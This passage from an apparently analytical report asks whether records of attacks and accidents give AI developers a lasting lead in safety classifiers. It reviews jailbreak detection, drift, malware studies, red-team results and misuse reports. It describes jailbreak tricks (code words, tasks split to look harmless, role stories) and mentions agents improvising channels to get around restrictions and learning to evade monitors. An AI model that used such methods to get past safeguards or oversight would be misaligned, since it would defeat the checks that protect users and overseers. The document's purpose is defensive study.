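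The method also needs records of harmless use. The researchers trained the detector on harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and measured false alarms on prompts from the same collection. They acknowledge that this partly explains why refusals hardly rose. A company whose users write differently might see more false alarms after each update and would need its own traffic to check whether it does.

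### Synthetic examples written from rules

For some kinds of abuse, a company needs a working detector before the first real attack succeeds. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what content to allow or block. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless exchanges for each rule. They then translated and rephrased the exchanges and disguised them with known jailbreak methods. Another model, given descriptions of those methods, invented further attacks.

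The researchers built a test set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods and disguises missing from the training data. In automated tests on held-out attempts, Claude blocked 95% with classifiers and 14% without them. When the researchers found a weakness, they could change the rules and generate new examples without collecting data by hand.

False alarms were the main difficulty. An early prototype, which the team built to be as hard to break as possible, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The improved chemical weapons version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, after the team wrote many more rules about harmless content, generated more varied examples and set new thresholds. Most of the improvement therefore came without training on customers' conversations, but the team needed real conversations to set the thresholds and measure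 the remaining false alarms.

The 0.38-point figure comes from a random sample of only 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. Later improvements are harder to measure. To tell a detector that refuses 0.05% of traffic from one that refuses 0.04%, an operator would need around 700,000 requests for each. This again favours companies with heavy traffic, although it's unclear how many customers would notice such a small difference.

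Public data can partly replace a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in three of their systems to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. On Anthropic's real traffic, the three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the thresholds set on public data kept false alarms under the target. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions instead and got several times as many false alarms as they had planned for. Whether the text comes from real users seems to matter more than whether those users are the company's own.

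In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers replaced a detector's harmless training examples with 450 safe requests that each contained an alarming word. The detector then rated 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts as almost certainly harmful. To bring false alarms back down, they had to raise the threshold to 0.9995 out of 1, where the detector caught only 40% of harmful requests. Adding a second set of harmless examples, based on real WildChat prompts, solved the problem. Increasing the number of requests with alarming words from 450 to 1,500 brought no further benefit.

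A public collection would be less useful to a service with unusual customers. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more on questions about chemistry than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A company that serves thousands of laboratories could learn to tell legitimate questions about toxins from suspicious ones. A rival with only WildChat would have few such questions to learn from.

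Real attacks also exposed a flaw that generated examples had not. Human testers split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model put it back together. They also got the model to answer in code words that looked innocent to a detector that read only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues then changed the design so that a single classifier reads the question and answer together. A handful of records was enough to reveal this flaw, and thousands more examples of the same attacks might not have fixed the old design.

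Anthropic invited and paid the testers who produced these records, and a well-funded newcomer could do the same. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on attacks by people whose work wasn't in the training data, so that it couldn't score well by recognising a familiar tester's style. A company that trains on all its real attacks has none left for a fair test, which is one reason to keep collecting them even after extra training examples stop helping much. The team suggests that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers, but it hasn't published a measurement of how much better.

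### Models that apply a written policy

The newest substitute for an archive of examples is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025. The models read a written policy along with each piece of content and decide whether the content breaks the policy. A company that uses them needs no training examples of its own, and it can change what the detector blocks by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for developers who don't have enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk.

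OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on a test in which an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, ahead of the much bigger GPT-5 at 43.2%. The general-purpose model that OpenAI used to build gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%. Training it to apply policies added almost 14 points and presumably took many examples. A small company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard benefits from that training without collecting the examples itself.

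OpenAI's unreleased internal version scored 52.2%. On ToxicChat, a public test based on real users' prompts, the gap was smaller, with F1 scores of 81.3% for the internal model and 79.3% for the larger public one. Some of OpenAI's lead may come from private data, but the internal model could also be larger or better designed.

Archives still have some value even by OpenAI's account. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. This gives a rough idea of how large an archive must be to beat a written policy, though OpenAI published no curve showing where the two cross or how that point varies between types of harm. Tens of thousands of examples is a lot for a start-up but a tiny fraction of what a large platform collects. gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's internal model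 also take too much computing power to check everything on a large platform, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers, which need training data, to choose what the internal model examines.

The report is even less informative about other languages. OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages, but only on general-knowledge questions in a chat. A model that answers exam questions well in Swahili may still misunderstand Swahili slang for a drug, and a company with many Swahili-speaking users would discover such mistakes first.

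Past incidents also help a company write its policy by showing what it needs to cover. For example, reports from users locked out of their own accounts may reveal that a rule against helping people break into accounts is unclear. The company can use labelled records of such cases to test each new wording before release. With 1,000 records, it could measure an accuracy of around 50% to within about three percentage points.

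## How quickly records of attacks and accidents lose value

A learning curve measures what a record adds when it is new, but whether a company keeps its lead also depends on how long the record stays useful. Studies of jailbreaks and malware measure this more directly than the half-lives of Reddit forums, which are a poor guide to it.

### Jailbreaks over ten months

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small open model from Meta to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and then ran it unchanged on the following nine months. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, though it still caught more than 94%.

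The fixed detector missed about 4% on average over the nine months. When the researchers retrained it every week, it missed 0.3%, whether people or the detector itself labelled the new prompts. A company in this position would need a month of human labels and a steady supply of traffic, but not a large archive or a permanent team of reviewers.

In these results, new records helped much more than a longer starting archive. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, a detector trained once on a week of labels missed 4.5% of later jailbreaks, and one trained once on a month of labels missed 3.1%. Weekly retraining with human labels cut the miss rate to 0.2% in both cases. Freshness probably accounts for only part of the gain, since the retrained detectors also had more data in total.

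### How a detector can learn from its own labels

In self-labelling, the current detector labels all the week's prompts. Engineers add these prompts to the training set, treating the labels as correct, and train a new detector on everything collected so far. The new detector then labels the next week's prompts.

This can work because most new jailbreaks resemble older ones. Suppose the detector recognises prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character with no rules. A new version adds a threat to deduct points whenever the character refuses. The detector recognises the character and labels the whole prompt harmful, so the next detector can learn that the points system is also a warning sign. If a later version drops the character but keeps the points, the new detector has a good chance of catching it.

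Each change has to be small enough for the current detector to label most prompts correctly. If an attack has nothing in common with earlier ones, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining on that label makes the next detector more confident in the mistake. Malware researchers call this self-poisoning, and *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that the errors spread rapidly when drift is severe. *MORPH* (2024) found that updating one Android malware detector on its own labels lowered its score by 2.65%. According to *ADAPT* (2025), that detector was already an improved version of an earlier one with the same problem.

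Piet and colleagues found similar failures when they started their self-labelling detector with only one week of human labels. It couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector retrained on human labels. When they retrained it only every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same as a detector they never retrained. Its labels were presumably less reliable because jailbreaks had more time to change between updates.

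Attempts to save money also increased misses. Retraining on only the half of the new prompts that the detector was least sure about raised misses from 0.2% to 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly worse than with no retraining. A detector about a third of the size missed 5.4% with its own labels but only 0.3% with human labels. Companies that need small, cheap detectors to screen all their traffic may therefore still depend on human reviewers, and those that can afford more reviewers could have an advantage.

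### Why deployed detectors may age faster

The researchers simulated much of the study's daily mix of jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers drew ten a day, using total votes to imitate novices and recent gains in votes to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They attached a different harmful request to each.

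Each text therefore appeared about 40 times on average. A detector that recognised a new text once or twice could learn to catch the remaining copies, which makes self-labelling easier than it would be if attackers kept rewriting their prompts. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. It measures how jailbreaks changed as users found new ones and developers trained models to resist the old ones, but not how they would change if a detector blocked them.

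The dataset covers only human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message and can be used with any harmful request. The researchers also tried two automated jailbreak methods missing from the training data. The self-labelling detector caught 10% of the prompts that got a harmful answer with one method and 14% with the other. The false positive figures are also uncertain, because 0.1% of the harmless prompts from the last nine months is fewer than 20 prompts.

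The prompts are also three years old. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that detectors can get much worse over time, and nobody seems to have published a similar study on recent jailbreaks. AI companies could run one on their own logs. Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from testing on that traffic, so the public can't tell how fast the most valuable archives go out of date.

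One way to reduce the problem is to look for something attackers can't easily change. The same team built a second system that runs only after a model has given a harmful answer. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the jailbreak.

This system needed no training on past jailbreaks, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated methods. But the check starts only after the model has given its first harmful answer, so the system is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking dangerous ones. Engineers can add the attacks it finds to the faster detector's training set.

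A company could also watch its traffic for signs that a new kind of jailbreak has arrived. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* points out that an ordinary statistical test for a change is meant to be run only once. If engineers run it every day until it gives a positive result, chance alone will eventually produce one, so they need a test designed for repeated checks.

### Android malware over twelve years

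Malware researchers have studied drift for much longer. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. A well-known detector had an F1 score of 0.85 when they mixed the years at random, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following years. Random mixing lets a detector train on relatives of malware that nobody would have seen yet in practice. The same problem could inflate the scores of any detector tested on examples from the period it was trained on.

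*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. The best detector, trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, missed 1.7% of malware from held-out months of those years, 50.5% from 2016 and 2017, and an average of 64.1% from 2018 to 2025.

Over the same period, its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A company that judged this detector by complaints about harmless apps it had blocked might think it was improving.

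The decline was also uneven. Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. A single half-life would describe this poorly, and a company that measured the loss in a year when it was small could badly underestimate the next year's loss.

New labels can prevent much of the loss. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector trained once on apps from 2013 with two methods that received up to 400 new labels a month. The table gives F1 scores for all three when they read an app's code and permissions without running it.

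| Method | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 400 labels a month, method of Chen, Ding and Wagner | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 400 labels a month, CADE | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

A small security company could probably label 400 samples. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human analysts can review about 80 samples a day, so 400 would take them five days. The difference between the two methods was larger than the difference between 400 labels with CADE and no new labels, which suggests that a rival with a better method could make up for having fewer records.

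Even the better method got worse over the years, and analysts can label only a tiny fraction of the roughly 300,000 new Android malware samples that appear each month. Security vendors may also take weeks to agree whether a new variant is malicious, so a record can lose some of its value before it has a reliable label.

CITADEL also uses the unlabelled apps. When the detector is at least 95% confident about an app, training pushes it to give the same verdict on a copy with some features randomly changed. The detector then has to rely on other features, which may include new ones. On LAMDA, CITADEL scored 0.78, while Chen, Ding and Wagner's method, which learns only from labelled apps, scored 0.43. Self-labelling can therefore help even when drift is severe, if analysts keep supplying some correct labels.

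These figures depend on how researchers choose their apps. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two respected datasets from the same years, and all five did better on one. Apps in that dataset were labelled malware only if at least 15 antivirus scanners flagged them, while the threshold in the other was four. Malware that 15 scanners recognise may be easier to detect. The two datasets also took their apps from different markets and dated them differently.

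Companies also told Chow and colleagues that malware still circulates years after it first appears. The team sampled apps created between 2014 and 2018 from the 2019 and 2025 versions of a large public archive. In the later version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families that a detector trained on apps from 2014 would have seen. Old malware had kept turning up, which is a reason to keep old records.

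The malware results span more than a decade and the jailbreak results less than a year, so they don't show whether malware or jailbreaks change faster. Neither group of researchers calculated how many fresh records would be worth as much as an old archive, so the six-month half-life in the earlier example remains a guess.

### From internet addresses to known images

How long a record stays useful seems to depend mainly on how easily an attacker can replace what it describes. Internet addresses are among the easiest things to replace. The security company GreyNoise analysed 4 billion malicious sessions over 90 days, many of them from home internet connections that attackers were using as a disguise. *The Invisible Army* (GreyNoise, 2026) reports that 78% of these home addresses appeared in only one or two sessions and then never again. GreyNoise sells information about attacks, so it benefits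 if customers stop trusting simple lists of addresses.

*The Light Is Blinking Red*, a report from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, gives a reason to believe that records of attacks lose value quickly. Internet providers regularly reassign home IP addresses, and ordinary members of the household may be using the same device as the attacker. An out-of-date blocklist entry can therefore block an innocent customer who now has that address, which is worse than missing an attack.

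Not all addresses disappear so quickly. Home connections accounted for only 22% of GreyNoise's sessions. *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019) found that reports of addresses used to exploit software flaws lasted about a week on average, but a few addresses stayed active much longer or kept coming back. The study suggests that blocklists could wait longer before removing an address, although this would also keep more innocent users blocked.

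Phishing domains last from hours to months, depending partly on what researchers measure. *INFERMAL* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed up for about an hour on average and about 18 hours at most. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured the time from detection to deregistration, which averaged 11.5 days. Domains used in text-message scams had a median lifetime of 118 days in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), partly because scammers registered the same names again.

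Speed matters more than the size of the archive if a phishing site is gone within hours. Defenders are often late, since half of the domains that attackers had registered themselves were already more than 16 days old when a blocklist first detected them. Replacing a domain is also cheap. *INFERMAL* found that nearly half of malicious domains cost $2 or less, and that faster suspension had little effect on which registration companies attackers chose. (Short lifetimes are only one weakness of lists like these. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, found significant limitations in the feeds that distribute them.)

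A domain that no longer works can still help train a detector. More than a third of the domains in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* contained the name of a well-known brand, and a detector can learn that pattern from dead domains as well as live ones. But patterns change too. Attackers registered 10,931 of the study's phishing domains ending in ".tk" in 2022, when a company was giving such domains away. The company stopped in 2023, and the study found only 52 from 2024. Detectors that relied on ".tk" as a warning sign lost a useful clue because the price changed, even though the attackers weren't reacting to the detectors.

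Jailbreak texts seem to stay in use for months, judging by how slowly the fixed detector's performance declined in 2023. Copying one is easy, but finding a new one that works takes skill or luck. Once someone posts one online, others may keep using it until developers train their models to resist it.

Attackers' working methods probably last longer still. A group can change its domain in minutes, but it needs more time to replace its tools, retrain its staff or find a new way to turn stolen passwords into money. Nobody seems to have directly measured how long methods last, but malware families, whose members share code or behaviour, offer a rough comparison. In the LAMDA dataset, only ten of 1,380 families appeared in every year covered between 2013 and 2024. Methods may outlast the families that use them, since a new family can steal passwords the same way an old one did.

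Fingerprints (hashes) of known illegal images may stay useful the longest. People who collect and trade these images want the particular image, so they can't replace it with a different one as a phisher replaces a domain. There doesn't seem to be a published half-life for these hashes, but in the first half of 2026, hash matching still produced far more of Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children than the company's classifier for new material did.

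Image fingerprints keep their value longest, but they do little to protect a company's lead because platforms already share them. The records that lose value fastest favour whoever sees new attacks first. Records of how attackers work fall between the two, and an archive is most likely to give a company an advantage when it holds years of these records that others don't have.

### Hazards that do not fight back

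Records of accidents might stay useful for longer than records of attacks, because the causes of accidents don't adapt to avoid detection. A crack in an aircraft wing, for example, doesn't move because inspectors have learned where to look. Studies of airlines and rocket launches support this to some extent, although they measured what organisations learned rather than how well a detector worked.

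Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier failures had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. They suggest that variety makes an airline search harder for causes instead of just blaming the pilot. Specialist airlines benefited most. Airlines with a broader range of operations learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. An AI company might likewise learn more from a few different failures than from many repeats of one, and a developer with a broad range of products could gain from reading its rivals' incident reports.

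In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly. Those lessons still faded even though no opponent was changing the hazard, probably for reasons inside the organisation, such as experienced engineers leaving or a new design replacing the one they understood.

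A written archive can slow this kind of forgetting only if people recognise which records matter. OpenAI's staff didn't recognise that the early alerts about its agents mattered.

Some AI failures are clearly like accidents. A coding agent might delete the wrong folder because two have similar names, or a detector might block a chemist's ordinary question about solvents. Nobody is trying to get past the company's checks in either case. Jailbreaks and scams are clearly attacks, and people will change them once they stop working.

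Agents that get around restrictions to finish a task are harder to classify as attacks or accidents. There may be no outside attacker, but an agent can look for another route when one is blocked. If a company blocks the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised, the next agents might find a different way to communicate. Training could make this worse if it penalises only the behaviour that a monitor catches, because the model may learn to do the same thing undetected. Records of these failures could then lose value as quickly as records of attacks.

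An accident can also give people the idea for an attack. Suppose an agent reads an email that happens to contain a sentence phrased as an instruction, and mistakenly follows it. Once people hear about this, somebody may put such sentences into emails on purpose and keep rewording them as companies learn to detect them.

### When the model changes

Records of both attacks and accidents can become obsolete when a developer replaces its model. One of the most popular jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' dataset told ChatGPT that its knowledge ended in 2021, so it wouldn't have heard of a "developer mode" introduced in 2022. That story is much less plausible for a model with more recent knowledge. Other jailbreaks stop working because the developer has trained the new model to refuse them.

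In these cases, only the finding that a jailbreak works goes out of date. The request inside it is still harmful, so a company can keep the "harmful" label for its next detector. The text of the jailbreak is also worth keeping, because somebody may try it on an older model or adapt it to the new one.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity depend more closely on that model. A new model represents the same prompt differently, so engineers have to run the old prompts through it and retrain the detector. A company can do this fairly easily if it kept the full text, but if it kept only scores or internal measurements, perhaps to protect customers' privacy, it may have to collect new data. Even with the text, examples that improve detection on one model can worsen it on another, as Tehabsim and colleagues found.

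Harmless traffic may change along with the model. When a chatbot gains the ability to run programs, for example, more programmers will ask it to open network connections or read system files. A detector trained on ordinary conversation can misclassify these requests as hacking. Its old threshold may then produce more false alarms than intended, even if attackers do nothing new. In the Android data, the structure of harmless apps changed more over the years than that of malware, according to Kamol and colleagues.

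Accident records may lose value most abruptly. An airline can fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report about a weak part stays relevant for as long as the part is in service. If an AI developer replaces its model twice a year, each new model may stop making the old mistakes and make different ones. Records of a model's own mistakes could therefore go out of date faster than aviation records, even though nobody is trying to evade the checks.

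Lessons about the system around the model should last longer. If an agent was able to delete a customer's database because its password gave it more access than it needed, a better model with the same password could do the same damage for a different reason, so the company still has to limit what that password allows.

Old incidents can also serve as tests. Before releasing a new model, engineers can recreate past failures and see which ones still happen, so a long archive keeps some value even after its records stop improving the detector. But a rival that obtained the tests could run them too, even if it had experienced none of the incidents.

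## Whether defenders can stay ahead of attackers who adapt

Drift makes records go out of date even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence and looks for attacks that the detector's training data don't cover. Drift and deliberate evasion can look the same on a chart of missed attacks, but a large archive gives much less protection against evasion than against drift.

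### Why a good record may not predict the next attack

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the ways to phrase a forbidden request. If attackers choose phrasings at random, it stops 99 requests in 100, and last month's results are a good guide to next month's. But an attacker who keeps trying new phrasings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300. The attacker can then reuse that phrasing, and the detector will miss it every time until somebody fixes the detector.

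More data can make the gaps smaller. Halving the gap from 1% to 0.5% doubles the average number of tries an attacker needs, from 100 to 200. With the exponent of 0.3 from the earlier error curve, the company would need an archive about ten times as large to do this, and a program can send the extra hundred messages in minutes. The larger archive therefore adds little protection unless each failed try also has consequences for the attacker, such as a banned account.

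A company can't fully test for this with its own archive either. OpenAI tests the monitor for its GPT-5.6 models partly on borderline requests from real traffic and on conversations that its investigators found. It has to write synthetic examples of harmful behaviour it hasn't seen in real traffic. The monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in this deliberately difficult test set, but an attacker would look for cases that resemble neither the real examples nor the synthetic ones. Researchers have broken most of the published defences they designed attacks for, including several whose inventors had reported almost no successful attacks.

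### A race between new attacks and fixes

A company that can't prevent every new attack can still limit how long each one works. If a new type of attack appears at regular intervals, and each works until the company releases a fix, then:

- share of time exposed = response time ÷ time between new attacks (at most 100%)

If a new type of attack appears every 30 days, a company that takes 14 days to respond is exposed 47% of the time, and one that takes three days is exposed 10% of the time. But if attackers need only three days to devise each new type, even the faster company is always exposed.

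That last figure applies only if attackers begin work on the next method before the current one fails. If they wait for the fix, three days of safety follow every three days of exposure, so the company is exposed half the time.

To respond to a new attack, a company has to notice it, label examples, and then train, test and release a fix. Extra traffic mainly helps with noticing. Suppose analysts spot a new method after people have used it ten times, and the other steps take four days. People use the method once a day on a small service, ten times a day on a larger one, and 100 times a day on the largest.

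| Uses of the new method per day | Days to notice | Total response | Exposed if attacks change every 30 days | Exposed if attacks change every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 days | 47% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 days | 17% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.1 days | 14% | 100% |

The first tenfold increase in traffic removes most of the exposure, and the second removes little more because labelling and release still take four days. A small company could get much of the same benefit by receiving examples from others. Against attackers who need only three days, extra traffic does not help until the company speeds up labelling and release.

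Harmless traffic can shorten the testing step a little, because any false alarms a fix causes show up sooner on a busy service. It doesn't help a reviewer decide whether an ambiguous request was malicious, and a busy service may have a longer queue of alerts to review.

The fix for Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is to measure response time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on June 12 and lifted them on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique. The technical work therefore took at most about 18 days, but that period also included negotiations with the government. Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone, so neither attackers nor customers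 could use it in the meantime.

The record that started this work came from outside researchers, not from Anthropic's customer traffic. Anthropic has since begun two efforts that a smaller developer could copy: it has opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

Fast fixes also tend to block too much. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only low-risk material. This safety margin gives the company time to respond to attacks it has not seen before, but it also blocks legitimate users' requests every day.

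### How long it takes to break AI safeguards

Developers have paid outsiders to attack their safeguards, and some of the defences have held for a long time. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Sharma and colleagues' classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. But that version also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week as a public challenge, and four people got past all eight levels.

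The next generation of safeguards did better. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack in over 1,700 hours of testing got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Governments, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak.

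Total hours are a rough measure, since a hundred people who each try the same well-known tricks for ten hours may learn less than one expert in a week. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, instead records how long its own experts need. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

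Seven hours is still only a working day for one expert, although UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects, partly because blocking it interferes with fewer legitimate uses. In one comparison from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

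Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment rather than to more capable models. A model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. UK AISI likewise found that the differences between systems usually depended on how much effort a company put into its defences and where it chose to use them. Neither source separates the effect of private records from that of staff, computing power or design, so a developer's strong defence may have little to do with having more users.

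The results for cybersecurity are less encouraging. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

UK AISI and OpenAI worked through several rounds of attacks and fixes on GPT-5.6. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers lack this access, so they would probably take longer.

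FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the same model without such help and found no universal jailbreak. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and used a program to recombine them, sending several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding one:

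| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The results of the two tests of GPT-5.6 are compatible, because FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort and only recombines known methods. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as this approach did. The $14,000 figure is therefore the cost of one kind of search, and a skilled attacker might find a cheaper way.

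FAR.AI also found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that already had a defence. The developers of the weaker models could presumably close much of the gap without anyone else's private records. This supports the view that, at least for common attacks, having a large archive matters less than deciding to build and run the defences.

Past progress doesn't always carry over to the next model. OpenAI measures how often its models respond safely to the most serious biology requests with the separate monitors switched off. It reports that the rate fell from 96.1% for GPT-5.4 to 95.8% for GPT-5.5 and 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the company's archive of safety data presumably grew throughout, then rose to 99.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this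 improvement to new training techniques. The company does reuse its old jailbreaks to check that the fixes still work.

OpenAI reports no successes for one kind of attack on its Dots agents. The agents read users' email, so an attacker can send them messages with hidden instructions to forward private information or divert a payment. OpenAI had another of its models write 16,600 attack emails and mixed them with harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. It then let the attacking model refine its emails using the agent's earlier responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

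This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks, because the attacker could adapt. But even if the 2,638 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about one in 900, which someone who sends millions of emails could exploit. Human testers also found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the situations it retested.

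Claims that somebody has broken a safeguard can be as hard to interpret as claims that nobody has. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With a common scale, defenders could tell whether serious jailbreaks are becoming rarer, which they can't learn from a simple count.

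### What the misuse reports add

Trials measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard, and developers' misuse reports describe attempts by people who had a reason to do so. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it and banning accounts.

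The case supports both sides. Because Anthropic held the records, it could see a pattern across many requests that no single request revealed. But the attackers had already reached some of their targets, and a better detector for individual prompts might not have stopped them.

A defence that works once may not end an attack. A Russian group kept rebuilding its malware, and a user apparently ran a campaign against Japan's prime minister without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI records a refusal as a success even if the attacker moves to another model.

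Companies' misuse reports can't show how often attackers succeed, because a company can only describe the misuse it detects. If the number of banned accounts doubles, there might be twice as many attackers, or the company might have become better at finding them. The reports are better evidence of how attackers adapt than of whether defenders are ahead.

### What happened with spam and payment fraud

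In 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Email providers had begun to train filters on messages that users marked as spam, and spammers responded by misspelling words, adding passages of ordinary text and putting their messages inside images. The filters improved enough that most people now see little spam, but spammers still send it.

Payment fraud followed a similar course. After banks introduced cards with chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic strips, fraud with counterfeit cards in shops eventually fell. Criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip offered no protection. Banks still lose money to fraud, but not enough to stop people using cards. Records of past fraud help banks spot suspicious payments, but the chip made counterfeiting harder without banks having to recognise each attempt.

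Scams are harder to contain because the victim often authorises the payment. Kelley and colleagues describe an arms race in which scammers' profits pay for increasingly sophisticated methods, and victims still lose billions of dollars a year.

The comparison with AI is encouraging for common, low-value abuse. A spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time, and a bank can refund a stolen payment. Cardholders also report charges they don't recognise, which gives banks many reliably labelled examples of fraud. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen, its developer can't reverse the damage and may never find out which conversation contributed, so matching the record of spam filters would not be enough for that kind of misuse.

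### Who gains more from each attempt

Attackers have an advantage in that they need a jailbreak to work only once, but each failed attempt on a company's own service gives the company some information. Suppose again that each try has a 1% chance of success, and that 5% of failures lead to a ban. The attacker would succeed with only about one account in six before it is banned, and so would need about six accounts on average. If the company halves the chance of success, the attacker would need about eleven. The extra accounts may cost more than the extra messages, especially if the company checks identities.

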